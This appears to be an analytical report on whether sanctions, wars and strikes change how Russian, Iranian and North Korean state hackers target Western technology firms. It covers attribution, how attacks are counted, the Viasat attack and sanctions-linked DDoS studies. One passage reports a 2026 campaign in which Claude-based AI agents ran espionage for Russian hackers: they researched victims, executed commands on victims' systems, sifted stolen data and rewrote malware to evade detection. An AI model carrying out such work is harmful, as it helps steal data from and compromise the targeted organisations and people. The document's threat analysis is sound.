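# How sanctions, strikes and wars change Russian, Iranian and North Korean attacks on Western technology companies

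## The attackers, their motives and how a change in targeting is measured

Russia, Iran and North Korea each run hacking units inside their armed forces and intelligence services. Those units, and the contractors and volunteer groups associated with them, regularly attack Western technology companies: software makers, cloud and telecoms providers, cryptocurrency exchanges and, in a few cases, developers of large AI models. Some of these companies own technology that the three states cannot legally buy. Others are suppliers, and breaking into them gives the attackers a way into their customers' networks.

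It is hard to establish whether crises change targeting, meaning the choice of whom to attack, by what method and for what purpose. Attacks often make the news shortly after a sanctions decision, an air strike or an invasion, but the timing alone doesn't show that the crisis caused them. *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (Gabbard, 2026), by the US Director of National Intelligence, gives three aims for hacking by these states and others: collecting intelligence, creating options for later disruption, and making money. None of these aims depends on a crisis, so a good share of the attacks that follow one would probably have happened anyway.

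### Who does the hacking

Three Russian services matter here. The GRU, the military intelligence service, is the most conspicuous. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia’s Foreign Intelligence Services*, its operations are often so brazen that they reveal its involvement. Three GRU units recur in the cases: Unit 26165, which spies on companies; Unit 74455, which researchers call Sandworm; and Unit 29155, to which the US cyber defence agency, CISA (2024), and its partners attribute espionage, sabotage and the WhisperGate malware used against Ukraine. The SVR, the foreign intelligence service, tries to stay undetected once it is inside a network. US authorities blame it for the compromise of the software company SolarWinds. The FSB, mainly a domestic security service, also hacks abroad, and the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Cyber Units* cites press reports of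 its close connections with criminal and civilian hackers.

Hacktivist groups attack in the name of a cause, and their ties to the state vary widely. CISA's *Pro-Russia Hacktivists Conduct Opportunistic Attacks Against US and Global Critical Infrastructure* (2025), written with European and other agencies, describes NoName057(16) as a covert project of a centre set up for the Kremlin. The centre's staff built the group's attack tool and chose its targets. The agencies think Unit 74455 probably supported the creation of another group, Cyber Army of Russia Reborn. US officials have gone further and said that the GRU "founded, funded and directed" that group, as Lawfare's *Dumb and Dumber* reports. Most of the other groups have no direct government ties. Groups with state backing don't always stay under state control. By September 2024 the administrators of Cyber Army of Russia Reborn had become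 unhappy with the GRU's funding and support, and they helped to start a new group without the GRU.

Iran divides its hacking between the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of the armed forces under the supreme leader, and the Ministry of Intelligence and Security, which belongs to the civilian presidency. The IRGC relies partly on contractors. Recorded Future (2024), a security company, studied leaked documents and public records and found a growing network of front companies that shared board members. The U.S. Treasury sanctioned two such companies for acting on behalf of the IRGC's Cyber-Electronic Command (*Treasury Designates Iranian Cyber Actors Targeting U.S. Companies and Government Agencies*, 2024). The same command was behind CyberAv3ngers, which posed as a protest group while it broke into American water systems in 2023, according to *Beyond Hacktivism* by CSIS,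 a Washington think tank.

The ministry also uses fronts, and it controlled the websites of Handala, a supposed hacktivist group that publishes stolen data and threatens dissidents, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Justice Department Disrupts Iranian Cyber Enabled Psychological Operations* (March 2026). But knowing whom a hacker works for isn't enough to establish why a particular attack took place, because the people who hack for the ministry also have their own interests. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Launches Unprecedented Campaign Against Iranian Regime on Economic D-Day* (August 2026) describes a group working for the ministry that stole data from American IT companies, defence contractors and hospitals. Some of its members put their own profits ahead of the ministry's operations, and in spring 2025 two of them stole data from an Iranian telecommunications company.

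North Korea has no comparable volunteer hackers. Most of its hackers work under the Reconnaissance General Bureau, an intelligence agency formed in 2009 that reports directly to Kim Jong-un. A North Korean statement in September 2025 called it the General Reconnaissance Information Bureau, and South Korea's government presumes that its role has grown as well, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea presumed to expand spy agency by bolstering intelligence capability* (2025). Lazarus, Kimsuky and Andariel are outsiders' names for groups within the agency. According to UN experts cited in The Record's *UN probing 58 alleged crypto heists by North Korea worth $3 billion*, these groups are tasked with obtaining valuable information and raising revenue. The two tasks overlap, because nearly all the groups steal money, some of them probably to pay for their own spying, according to *Beyond Lazarus*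 (Clifford, Chavane and Vaidya, 2026). Thousands of IT workers also use false identities to get remote jobs at foreign companies, send their salaries home and sometimes use their access for further attacks. The units share staff, malware and servers, so it is difficult to tell which one carried out a given operation, as MITRE ATT&CK's public catalogue of hacking groups warns in its entry *Lazarus Group*.

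### Kinds of attack and how long they take

A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack floods a website or service with traffic from many machines so that users cannot reach it. This takes little skill. NoName057(16) gives its followers a ready-made attack program and its administrators pick the targets, so the group can attack a new company within hours of a news story.

A wiper is malicious software that destroys data or disables machines. Crude wipers are not especially hard to write. It is harder to get far enough into a company's network to run one on thousands of computers. Handala claimed a destructive attack on an American medical technology company on 11 March 2026, eleven days after the war with Iran began. That was enough time for a quick break-in with a stolen password, but the timing fits equally well with the hackers having had access since before the war.

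Hackers who spy usually get in with a deceptive email or a known software flaw, collect more passwords and then read what they can until someone notices. In several cases, Russian state hackers kept their access for at least six months, according to an HSToday report on a US government advisory. An intrusion that a company discovers in the week after an invasion may therefore have begun before it.

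The most demanding method is usually a supply-chain compromise, in which attackers reach many organisations by tampering with software or a supplier that those organisations rely on. Intruders were inside SolarWinds by September 2019, customers began to receive the altered software in March 2020, and the compromise was discovered that December. Some supply-chain compromises take less effort. For example, someone who steals the login of a volunteer maintaining a popular free software package can publish a malicious update the same day.

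Because of these lead times, a crisis can easily cause a DDoS the next morning but not a deep intrusion that began the previous autumn. It can still change what the intruders do with their access. If they had been reading email and now decide to wipe the machines, the crisis has changed the purpose of the attack but not the choice of victim.

### Five routes from a crisis to a company

Retaliation is an attack meant to punish or answer a specific act. If retaliation drives targeting, attacks should start within days or weeks of the act, since an attack two years later would hardly look like punishment. The victims should come from the country that acted or have some symbolic link to it. The attackers should also want an audience, so they should use a DDoS, a wiper or a public leak and state their grievance. Handala stated one in March 2026, when it called its attack a response to cyberattacks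 against Iran's side. Such a statement is weak evidence by itself, because a group can attach a grievance to any break-in it has already made.

Wartime collection means spying on companies because they hold information useful to a war. It may start before the fighting, while the attacker is still planning, and should last as long as the information is useful. The likely victims are companies that carry aid or run the enemy's communications, wherever they are based, and the attacker is unlikely to claim responsibility. The clearest example is Unit 26165's campaign against Western logistics and technology companies, including those involved in delivering aid to Ukraine. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners date the campaign from 2022.

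Sanctions and export controls (rules that ban or require a licence for selling particular goods, software or knowledge abroad) might also push a state to steal what it can no longer buy. The Korea Times (2024) reported a joint warning about Andariel's spying on defence, aerospace, nuclear and engineering organisations, which are the kinds of victims this motive predicts. The intrusions should be quiet and spread over years, because shortages take time to have an effect and designs take time to copy. This prediction is the hardest of the five to test, since a sanctioned state has other ways of getting the goods. The U.S. Treasury's *Economic Fury Targets Iranian Network Defrauding U.S. Firms to Supply Tehran's Military*, from May 2026, describes buyers who impersonated American companies to obtain restricted products. If fraud and smuggling work well enough, tighter controls may produce no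 extra hacking.

A state short of money under sanctions can steal it. If that is the motive, the victims are likely to be those who hold money that is easy to move, above all cryptocurrency companies, and the timing is likely to depend more on opportunity than on diplomacy. North Korea fits this pattern so far, because its thefts have grown without a new UN resolution to explain the rise. The Security Council passed the last of its main sanctions resolutions on the country in 2017. UN experts were investigating thefts of about $3 billion over six years, or half a billion a year, while Gabbard put the 2025 total at probably $2 billion.

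The remaining route is opportunism, in which attackers hit whoever happens to be exposed and often add a political reason afterwards. Such attacks should cluster when public attention is high, use methods that take little effort and hit victims with little in common. CISA and its partners describe how pro-Russian groups break into industrial control devices. The groups scan the internet for devices that accept remote connections, guess the password, change some settings while recording the screen, and disconnect. They look up the company only after the attack.

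Retaliation and opportunism are easy to confuse because both produce noisy attacks soon after a crisis, and both come with a political statement. The choice of victims is better evidence of motive than the timing or the statement. A group that repeatedly attacks one well-defended company and ignores easier targets probably chose that company for a reason, while attacks on unrelated small businesses with default passwords suggest opportunism.

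### Why the counts mislead

To show that a crisis changed targeting, one would need to know how many attacks would have happened without it, and nobody does. Recorded Future (2026) found that Russian state groups targeted the United States and Canada more than they had in 2024. But a security company can count only the attacks it detects, and 2024 was also a year of war and sanctions. Attackers also change targets for domestic reasons. Clifford and colleagues observe that North Korean units move quickly to new missions after Kim's speeches to the ruling party. Cryptocurrency thefts rose when he shifted policy towards the economy in 2018, but the cryptocurrency market was also growing fast.

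Many victims don't report attacks, either because they fear lawsuits and lost customers or because they never notice them. Disclosure rules also affect how many attacks become known. Since December 2023, companies listed in the United States have had to report a cyber incident within four business days of judging it material, which would raise the count even if hackers had changed nothing.

Hacktivists, by contrast, cause overcounting. CISA and its partners warn in their 2025 advisory that pro-Russian groups regularly make false or exaggerated claims and sometimes claim an intrusion jointly, so a careless analyst could count it twice. War makes these problems worse because governments issue warnings, security teams search their networks harder and find old intrusions, and journalists print claims they would otherwise have ignored.

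An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Let A be the number of real attacks in a month, d the share of them that becomes public, and F the number of false or repeated claims that get into the count. The reported number is then

R = d × A + F.

Reported attacks can double after a war starts even if the number of real attacks stays the same. Suppose hackers carry out 200 attacks a month, a fifth of them become public, and 5 false claims are also reported. The reported total is 0.2 × 200 + 5 = 45. After the war starts, the hackers still carry out 200 attacks a month, but 30% become public because everyone is looking harder, and hacktivists raise the number of false claims to 30. The reported total is now 0.3 × 200 + 30 = 90. Removing the false claims only partly corrects the error, because genuine reports still rise from 40 to 60.

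The count can also hide a real increase. If the hackers doubled their attacks to 400 but became so stealthy that only a tenth came to light, the count would be 0.1 × 400 + 5 = 45, the same as before. It is therefore easy to overcount retaliation and to miss wartime intelligence collection. Comparing the targeted companies with similar ones that have no connection to the crisis partly corrects for this. If reports of attacks on the unconnected companies rise just as much, better reporting is a likely explanation.

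Evidence about a single attack can range from a group's threat or claim to the company's confirmation that something happened. Attribution, which means judging who did it and giving the evidence, is a separate step that often comes later. It can also change. CSIS listed Handala among groups with no official link to Iran's government, whereas the Justice Department places its websites under the ministry's control. A dataset based on the CSIS list would therefore record a Handala attack as independent activism, while one based on the Justice Department's account would record it as a state operation.

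### The crises, by date

Some of these events lack a precise date. North Korea has been under UN sanctions since 2006, so there is no recent period before them to use for comparison. The 2026 war has a clear start but no clear end. *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (Salem, 2026) described intensified diplomacy in November, but ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported that by 7 December the talks had stalled and the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than at the start of the war.

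| Date | Event | Whose hackers are in question |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2017 | The UN Security Council passes ten sanctions resolutions on North Korea | North Korea |
| 2012 | The US and the EU tighten sanctions on Iran's banks and oil exports | Iran |
| March 2014 | Russia annexes Crimea; the first US and EU sanctions follow | Russia |
| 3 January 2020 | A US drone strike kills the IRGC general Qassem Soleimani | Iran |
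| 24 February 2022 | Russia invades Ukraine; Western governments widen sanctions and export controls | Russia |
| 7 October 2023 | Hamas attacks Israel; the war in Gaza begins | Iran and hacktivist groups |
| 13–24 June 2025 | Israel and Iran fight a twelve-day war; the US bombs Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June | Iran |
| September 2025 | UN and European sanctions on Iran return | Iran |
| 28 February 2026 | The US and Israel attack Iran and kill its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei | Iran |
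| June 2026 | The US and Iran sign a memorandum aimed at ending the war | Iran |
| 24 August 2026 | The US Treasury begins a new sanctions campaign against Iran | Iran |

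## The 2022 invasion of Ukraine: sabotage in Ukraine and spying on its technology suppliers

When Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, many people expected its hackers to attack Western countries as well. Some commentators predicted the "first full-scale cyberwar", as Vu, Thomas and colleagues (2022) recall in *Getting Bored of Cyberwar*. In March President Joe Biden warned American companies that Russia might attack them in response to sanctions. The fear had a precedent in NotPetya, a destructive program that Sandworm, the GRU's Unit 74455, released in Ukraine in 2017. It spread by itself from one network to the next and damaged companies in many other countries.

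No attack on that scale hit the West in 2022. Russian military hackers knocked out one American company's service on the morning of the invasion and used wiper malware against Ukrainian organisations for months. Outside Ukraine, the Russian intelligence services mostly spied.

### The attack on Viasat

Viasat, an American satellite company, bought the KA-SAT satellite in April 2021 and used it to sell broadband across Europe. Skylogic, a subsidiary of the European operator Eutelsat, still ran the ground network. The Ukrainian armed forces used the service, and British officials believe they were the main target of the attack, according to Computer Weekly's *NCSC pins Viasat cyber attack on Russia*.

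According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), the intruders got in through a misconfigured VPN appliance, a device that lets staff connect from outside. From there they reached the part of the network that operators use to manage the system, and then the segment that controls customers' modems. Viasat gives no date for the break-in.

At about 03:02 UTC on 24 February, several modems in Ukraine began to flood the network with traffic, which made it hard for other modems to stay connected. Staff at the two companies forced these modems offline, but others kept taking their place for several hours. Meanwhile the number of working modems fell slowly until about 04:15, then much faster as large numbers across Europe dropped off over the next 45 minutes. The intruders had sent ordinary management commands to many modems at once, overwriting data that a modem needs to join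 the network. A factory reset could repair the damage, but for many customers a new modem was quicker, and by 30 March Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements.

The Viasat attack disconnected several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. Either the attackers had no easy way to single out the Ukrainian modems or they didn't care about the others. In a Reuters report cited in Steinbrecher's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, a Ukrainian official described a "huge loss in communications" at the start of the war.

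Britain, the EU and the United States attributed the attack on Viasat to Russia, and Britain specifically blamed Russian military intelligence, the GRU. All three said the attack began about an hour before the invasion, so the attackers were probably active before Viasat's staff noticed anything. The attack therefore could not have been retaliation for the sanctions that followed the invasion. The GRU had prepared it and targeted Viasat, a Western technology company, because of one of its customers.

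### Wipers inside Ukraine

Sandworm had already launched a wiper called FoxBlade against 19 Ukrainian government bodies and infrastructure operators on 23 February. Over the next four months Russian hackers used eight destructive programs against 48 Ukrainian organisations, according to Microsoft's *Defending Ukraine* (2022). They typically got in by phishing or similar means, took over hundreds of computers and then tried to spread the malware to thousands more on the same network. Most of the programs overwrote or deleted data, often so thoroughly that the machine could no longer start. One, Industroyer2, was built for industrial equipment and could interfere with physical processes.

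Microsoft thinks the Russian military coordinated some of these attacks with its missiles and troops. On 2 March 2022, Microsoft saw Russian hackers moving through the network of Ukraine's nuclear power company, and the next day Russian troops occupied its largest plant. When missiles struck railway substations in Lviv on 3 May, Sandworm was already inside transport networks there. These cases are suggestive, but the hackers and the army were both attacking many targets that spring, so some overlaps would have happened by chance.

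Western technology companies were by then part of Ukraine's defence. A week before the invasion, Ukraine's parliament changed the law to let government data leave the country. Microsoft then helped move the data and systems of 20 ministries and more than 100 state agencies and companies to data centres abroad. This proved useful when a Russian missile hit a government data centre early in the war. With Ukraine's permission, Microsoft also remotely switched on a protective setting on government computers across the country. Microsoft valued its total support by June 2022 at $239 million. It was an obvious target if Russia wanted to punish companies for helping Ukraine.

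Sandworm kept wiping Ukrainian companies' data long after the first months of the invasion. In July 2025 hackers broke into a grain logistics company, stayed hidden for two months and then destroyed its data. The security company ESET attributed the operation to Sandworm and a second group, according to The Insider's *GRU-linked hackers wiped data at Ukrainian grain company after two-month intrusion* (2026).

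### Spying abroad in the first four months

Microsoft detected Russian attempts to break into 128 organisations in 42 countries outside Ukraine between the invasion and June 2022. Government agencies made up 49% of the targets, IT companies 20% (about 26 companies), critical infrastructure operators 19%, and think tanks, aid groups and other non-governmental organisations 12%.

Russian hackers succeeded 29% of the time, and Microsoft confirmed that they took data in a quarter of those cases. If these rates apply to organisations, the hackers got into about 37, with confirmed thefts from about 9. The real figures are probably higher, because most of the victims ran their own servers, where Microsoft could see less.

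Microsoft says that Russian services stepped up their spying on Ukraine's allies, but it gives no count for the months before the invasion, so its figures can't show how large the increase was. Its breakdown by country is more informative. Poland, through which most military and humanitarian aid passed, received 8% of the intrusions, and Latvia and Lithuania together received 14%. These three fairly small countries therefore received 22%, compared with 12% for the United States. Russia has long spied on its neighbours, so the war doesn't account for all of this. But Microsoft also saw activity rise in the Nordic countries and Turkey during the last two months of the period. Finland and Sweden applied to join NATO in May 2022, and Turkey objected, which gave Russia new reasons to spy on their governments.

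### How quickly volunteers lost interest

Vu and colleagues, most of them at Cambridge, studied the low-level hackers whom many had expected to fight alongside the states. Their data run from two months before the invasion to four months after it. To count defacements, in which an attacker replaces a website's content with a message, they used five archives where hackers post their successes. They collected about 358,000 reports and kept 274,963 after removing duplicates and doubtful claims. They also recorded 1.7 million DDoS attacks using decoy servers, which attackers mistook for machines that could amplify their traffic.

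| Attack | Peak | Comparison | How long the increase lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defacements of Russian sites | 209 on 24 February, 14.48% of the world total | 0.60% the day before | About two weeks |
| Defacements of Ukrainian sites | 69 on 26 February, 6.30% of the world total | 0.47% the day before | About two weeks |
| DDoS attacks in Russia | 1,137 victims on 6 March | First rise on 2 March, with 851 victims | About a month |
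| DDoS attacks in Ukraine | 1,296 victims on 31 March | First notable spike on 10 March, with more than 526 victims | About a month |

The defacement figures are shares of a world total, so better reporting of attacks in general can't explain the jump. The war changed defacers' targets within hours. But very few people were responsible, and a single hacker carried out 178 of the defacements in Russia on the day of the invasion. Without that person, Russia's share would have been about 2.5%, still four times the previous day's share.

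Few of the attackers seem to have cared much about the war. Of the 5,899 defacements in the two countries over the whole six months, 4.85% carried a message supporting Ukraine and 1.75% carried one supporting Russia. Nearly half were done for amusement or reputation. One of the two defacers the researchers interviewed said, "I join fast and leave fast". Most of the sites were unimportant, because the hackers scanned for any .ru or .ua address with a known weakness.

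The IT Army of Ukraine, a volunteer group that the Ukrainian government had called for, had more influence on DDoS attacks. It posted lists of Russian targets on Telegram, and about 31% of the listed internet addresses appear among the study's DDoS victims. Its followers' interest also fell after the first weeks, even though the organisers kept posting targets.

The study covers attacks on Russia and Ukraine, so it doesn't directly measure attacks on Western companies. It also excludes all state operations, as well as DDoS attacks sent directly from the attackers' own machines. Its finding that attackers quickly lost interest may therefore not apply to groups with state support. NoName057(16), for example, was still active enough in late 2025 for Western agencies to warn about it.

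### Why no destructive wave reached the West

Microsoft attributes the limited damage in Ukraine mainly to improved defences. In March 2022 Sandworm tried to wipe the computers of a shipping company in Lviv, and Microsoft's security software recognised the program and blocked it automatically. Microsoft sells this software, so it has an interest in the explanation, but the case is concrete evidence for it. It is weak evidence about the West, though. If good defences had stopped a wave of wiper attacks there, security companies should have found failed wipers on Western networks. Microsoft, which was watching networks in both places, reported instead that Russia had been careful to keep its wipers inside Ukraine.

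Perhaps Russia lacked the capacity. It probably had enough hackers, since Microsoft had counted at least six Russian state groups at work in the conflict by April 2022, and the services still had enough people to try to break into 128 organisations abroad. But it may have run short of networks it had already broken into. A spy can use the same access for months, whereas a wiper usually destroys it, and the hackers then have to find a new way in. Sandworm used up a lot of access in Ukraine that spring. Destructive attacks there fell in about May, which Microsoft connects with the army's move to the Donbas, but they would also have fallen if the unit was running out of networks it could already get into.

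Deterrence fits the pattern better. A Russian government that feared a Western response would avoid destroying things in NATO countries but would go on spying, because states rarely treat spying as an act of war. The design of the wipers also suggests restraint. In 2017 Sandworm wrote a program that spread across borders by itself, but in 2022 it used programs that stayed within the victim's network. That was presumably a choice, though it could also have been made to protect Russian companies, which a program that spreads freely can damage.

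The GRU's Viasat attack does not fit this explanation well, because it cut off tens of thousands of customers outside Ukraine. Russian restraint may also have weakened since then. *Kyberválka na Ukrajině, srpen 2026* (2026), by the Czech aid group Team 4 Ukraine, cites a Polish investigation of a 2025 incident in the energy sector as an example of Russian attacks on European infrastructure.

The remaining possibility is that Russia gave priority to Ukraine. Sandworm was the unit most likely to attack Western infrastructure, and the army needed it in Ukraine. But deterrence would produce nearly the same pattern of wipers in Ukraine and spying elsewhere. A long pause in the fighting might show which explanation is right, because hackers with less to do in Ukraine would then either attack the West or hold back, but there has been no such pause. The evidence supports deliberate containment better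 than weakness or strong Western defences, but it is unclear how much of the containment was due to fear and how much to the demands of the war.

### The search for aid shipments

As the war went on, Western companies became more useful to Russia as sources of information. In May 2025, 21 agencies from 11 countries described how the GRU's Unit 26165 had targeted the companies that move aid to Ukraine. According to NSA's *Russian GRU Targeting Western Logistics Entities and Technology Companies* (2025), the unit expanded this effort when Russian forces failed to reach their objectives and Western countries sent aid. It targeted dozens of organisations in 13 countries, including ports, airports, shipping and rail businesses, air traffic management, defence companies and IT service providers.

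The hackers used familiar methods to break in. They guessed passwords, sent emails in the recipient's language that led to fake login pages, and exploited known flaws in common software. One flaw, in Microsoft Outlook, let them use a calendar invitation to make the victim's computer send them a scrambled form of the user's password. Once inside, they looked up who coordinated transport and which other companies worked with the victim, then targeted some of those companies. They also changed mailbox permissions so that they could keep reading email, and came back periodically to collect new messages.

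The information the hackers sought is the best evidence of why they chose these companies. They looked for accounts with access to train schedules and shipping manifests, which gave the sender and recipient of aid shipments, the train, plane or ship number, the route, the container numbers and the contents. Much of this is out of date within days or weeks, so it is valuable mainly to someone who wants to follow a shipment, or perhaps to attack it.

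The same unit probably watched the shipments through security cameras near border crossings, military sites and railway stations. In a sample of more than 10,000 cameras that it tried to access, 81.0% were in Ukraine, 9.9% in Romania and 4.0% in Poland. It was trying to access cameras in Ukraine by March 2022, within weeks of the invasion.

The motive is less certain for the technology companies than for the transport companies, because the agencies don't say how many of the victims were IT providers or what the hackers took from them. An IT provider may have held shipping data itself or offered a way into a customer's network. The agencies found that the unit exploited business relationships to get from one organisation to another.

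### Microsoft and Hewlett Packard Enterprise

Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, also broke into two large American technology companies during the war. In late November 2023 its hackers got into an old test account at Microsoft using a password spray, which means trying a few likely passwords on many accounts. They used the test account's permissions to read the email of some senior leaders and of staff in security, legal and other departments. Microsoft detected the intrusion on 12 January 2024. Microsoft (2024) attributed it to Midnight Blizzard, its name for the SVR group, and said the hackers had first searched for information about themselves.

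By March the attackers had used the stolen email to reach some of Microsoft's source code and internal systems, and they were trying passwords and other secrets that customers had shared with the company by email. Microsoft (2024) also reported that some parts of the attack, such as password sprays, had grown as much as tenfold between January and February. The stolen messages included correspondence with US government agencies, according to CISA's *ED 24-02* (2024), an emergency order to those agencies.

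The hackers had access to Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which sells servers and IT services, for longer. They got into its cloud email in May 2023, and the company learned of it on 12 December, according to Board Cybersecurity's *2024-01-24 Hewlett Packard Enterprise Co Cybersecurity Incident* (2024). They stole data from cybersecurity staff and other employees, Bajak (2024) reported.

The SVR's intrusions at Microsoft and HPE began about six months apart, but the companies announced them within a week of each other in January 2024. This made it look as if the SVR had suddenly begun targeting technology companies. HPE made its announcement under an American disclosure rule that had taken effect the month before.

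The SVR's intrusions at Microsoft and HPE were probably routine espionage that would have happened without the invasion. Spy services always want to know what their opponents have found out about them, and the SVR had broken into SolarWinds before the invasion. Microsoft did not report that the hackers searched for information about its Ukrainian customers or its aid to Ukraine. The main reason to suspect a link to the war is that Microsoft was defending Ukrainian government networks and publishing what it knew about Russian hackers, which probably made its security staff's email more valuable to the SVR in wartime. There is even less evidence of a link for HPE.

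### What the 2026 cases add

The SVR's choice of victims looks different in a campaign that came to light in September 2026. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude AI models, found that a Russian-speaking group had used Claude to run much of a spying operation against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group's behaviour was consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard. Ukraine's drone industry was one of its main targets, according to The Insider's *Russia-linked hackers used Claude agents to target Ukraine* (2026). The hackers copied the email of at least two makers of drone components, attacked a manufacturer of military drones and stole a software development kit for a system that lets drones interpret camera images. They then spent several days working out how the system was built and who supplied its parts, and found information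 about a product that was not yet public.

AI agents built on Claude did much of the work, including researching victims, running commands on their systems and sorting through hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. The agents also checked whether security tools had begun to recognise the group's malware, and rewrote it if so. Anthropic, which supplied Claude, blocked the accounts. There is no sign that the hackers tried to break into Anthropic itself.

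The group also broke into at least three companies that provide hotel Wi-Fi and used their networks to try to infect guests' devices. It was particularly interested in Ukrainian officials and employees of drone manufacturers. Like Viasat in 2022, the Wi-Fi companies were attacked because of who might be using their service. The war doesn't explain everything the group did, since it also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology organisation in North Africa.

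This evidence is partly circular, because Anthropic based its attribution partly on the choice of targets. An analyst who assumes that Russian spies target Ukrainian drone makers will tend to attribute spying on those companies to Russia. The thefts still show that whoever committed them was interested in the war.

The motive for hacking defence companies elsewhere in Europe is harder to establish, because Russia would want to know about NATO warships and aircraft engines even in peacetime. In July 2026 an employee of a naval shipbuilder opened a malicious Word document, and over the following week hackers from Unit 26165 repeatedly returned to a compromised computer to steal passwords. They also hacked a maker of military aircraft engines and a law enforcement agency. The security company Symantec detected activity from 24 July to 24 September (Antoniuk, 2026, *Defense contractors in two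 NATO allies hacked in recent Russia-linked campaign*). A Symantec analyst speculated that the hackers might have been targeting countries that were helping Ukraine, but he called the motive uncertain (Starks, 2026, *Russian GRU hackers hit NATO shipbuilder, aircraft engine maker, law enforcement agency*).

In July 2026 Western agencies warned that a Russian group called Laundry Bear had compromised more than 10 Western organisations with emails that took effect as soon as someone viewed them (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Russian hackers can steal government emails without victims clicking a link*). CNN described attacks of this kind on American nuclear scientists and defence contractors. According to a Ukrainian summary of CNN's reporting, the hackers wanted information that could help Russia in the war, but they were also interested in nuclear fusion (InternetUA, 2026, *Хакери з РФ атакують вчених-ядерників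 та співробітників оборонних компаній США*).

The hackers had tried similar techniques on Ukrainian victims first, as Osmanqizi (2026) notes in *Russian Hackers Target US Nuclear Scientists After Testing Cyberattacks on Ukraine*. Their attacks in Ukraine had given them practice they could use against American organisations, including some with no part in the war. Fusion research has no use at the front, and Russian spies would probably have targeted it even without the war.

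## Sanctions on Russia since 2014: service disruptions and theft of restricted technology

The United States and the EU first sanctioned Russia over Ukraine in March 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea, and have added many more sanctions since. Sanctions are in one way a better test of retaliation than wars, because governments impose them often and on known dates. If sanctions provoke attacks, a pattern should appear across many decisions. Sanctions may also have a slower effect by giving Russia a reason to steal technology it can no longer buy.

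### Lutscher's study of sanctions and DDoS attacks

In *Digital Retaliation?* (2021), the political scientist Philipp Lutscher tested whether DDoS attacks increased after the US or the EU threatened or imposed sanctions on any country between 2008 and 2016. He used internet traffic data from CAIDA, a research centre at the University of California, San Diego. Earlier researchers had mostly counted attacks in English-language news reports, which are more likely to cover large, successful attacks and countries already in the news.

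Lutscher, Weidmann and colleagues (2019), in *At Home and Abroad*, an earlier study of elections, explain how CAIDA detects attacks. Many attackers hide by putting false return addresses, picked at random, on the traffic they send. The target's server then replies to those addresses. CAIDA monitors a block of about 1/256 of all addresses under IPv4, the older internet addressing system, and sees any replies that arrive there. If a server sends n replies to random addresses, the chance that at least one reaches CAIDA is

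1 − (255/256)^n.

The chance of detecting an attack that produces 1,000 replies is about 98%. Most attacks produce far more replies, so the method can also detect small and failed attacks. It recorded more than 22 million attacks between 2008 and 2016.

But CAIDA's data omit attackers who use real IP addresses and don't show where an attacker is or whether the motive is political, so researchers can only look for a rise above the usual number of attacks on servers in a given country.

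Lutscher found such a rise around the time of the 2014 sanctions on Russia, in several of the countries that had imposed them. But he found no apparent pattern across all the US and EU sanctions. For sanctions against technologically advanced countries alone, he found a systematic rise in attacks on the United States, according to a summary by the University of Oslo, his employer at the time.

An earlier version of the study formed part of Lutscher's dissertation, *Censor & Contend* (2020), which considered two reasons for an attack. A government might want to win concessions, in which case it should also attack after a mere threat of sanctions, while the other side can still back down. Or governments and angry citizens might want to show their discontent. He found no increase in attacks after threats and an increase in only a few cases after sanctions took effect, which is evidence against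 the first reason. In *Iranian Cyberattacks* (2020), he thought the 2014 attackers were more likely patriotic groups and citizens than the Russian state, though he allowed that the government might have sponsored them.

### How one case can mislead

The rise in DDoS attacks around the time of the 2014 sanctions does not by itself show that sanctions provoke such attacks. The sanctions came within weeks of the annexation of Crimea, and Lutscher's 2020 article dates the rise to the beginning of the Crimean crisis. Russians angry with the West over Ukraine might have attacked without any sanctions. DDoS attacks were also becoming more common worldwide from about 2012, so a comparison of one month with an earlier one would often have found an increase anyway.

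Chance also produces misleading cases. Suppose sanctions have no effect, and a researcher examines 100 sanctions decisions with a test that wrongly finds an increase in attacks 5% of the time. About five decisions will still seem to have provoked attacks, and people will write about those five.

The result for technologically advanced countries is better evidence than a single case. It also makes sense, because such countries have more people who can carry out attacks. But Russia was probably the most important of these countries, so the events of 2014 may account for much of the result.

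Counting attacks by server location can also mislead, because opposition groups and independent media in authoritarian countries often host their websites abroad. Lutscher and Weidmann's team found that when very authoritarian countries held elections, attacks rose by almost 15% in the countries that hosted their news sites. Some of the attacks on American servers after sanctions may therefore have been attempts to silence the sanctioned government's critics.

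### How NoName057(16) gives out its targets

Evidence for the years since 2022 is more direct because researchers can read the target lists of NoName057(16), the pro-Russian group whose attack program is called DDoSia. Recorded Future's *Anatomy of DDoSia* (2025) describes how volunteers receive the lists. A volunteer registers through a Telegram bot and receives a file with a personal code. DDoSia uses the code to log in to one of the group's servers, sends an encrypted description of the volunteer's computer and then downloads an encrypted list of targets. Each entry gives a website and a type of attack. The list also contains rules for adding random data to the requests, which makes them harder to filter out. The group pays contributors in cryptocurrency.

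The operators who choose DDoSia's targets add them in two batches on weekdays, one between about 8 and 10 a.m. Moscow time and the other at about 2 p.m. They mostly skip the afternoon batch at weekends. A change in targets therefore reflects a decision by a few people who seem to work office hours.

The attacks need little traffic if the operators choose the right pages. DDoSia often targets login, password reset and search pages, according to *What the Recent DDoSIA Campaigns in Denmark Tell Us* by CSIS, a security company unrelated to the Washington think tank of the same name. Each request to such a page makes the server do work, such as searching a database, so a small company's website can fail quite easily.

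*Estimating the Societal Cost of DDoS Attacks* (Álvarez, 2025) analysed 304,659 attacks logged between 8 February 2023 and 14 July 2025. They involved 5,895 targets in 29 countries, or about 52 attacks per target. The total doesn't measure how many websites went down. Ukraine received 63,749 of the attacks, or 21%. The Czech Republic, Poland, Germany and France came next, with 14,000 to 18,000 each.

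Lutscher's method detects only attacks that use false return addresses, so it would have missed many of these. Nearly half of the attacks in the logs were of types that need a two-way connection, which an attacker can't maintain with a false return address. His finding of no general pattern up to 2016 therefore doesn't rule out that NoName057(16) reacted to sanctions.

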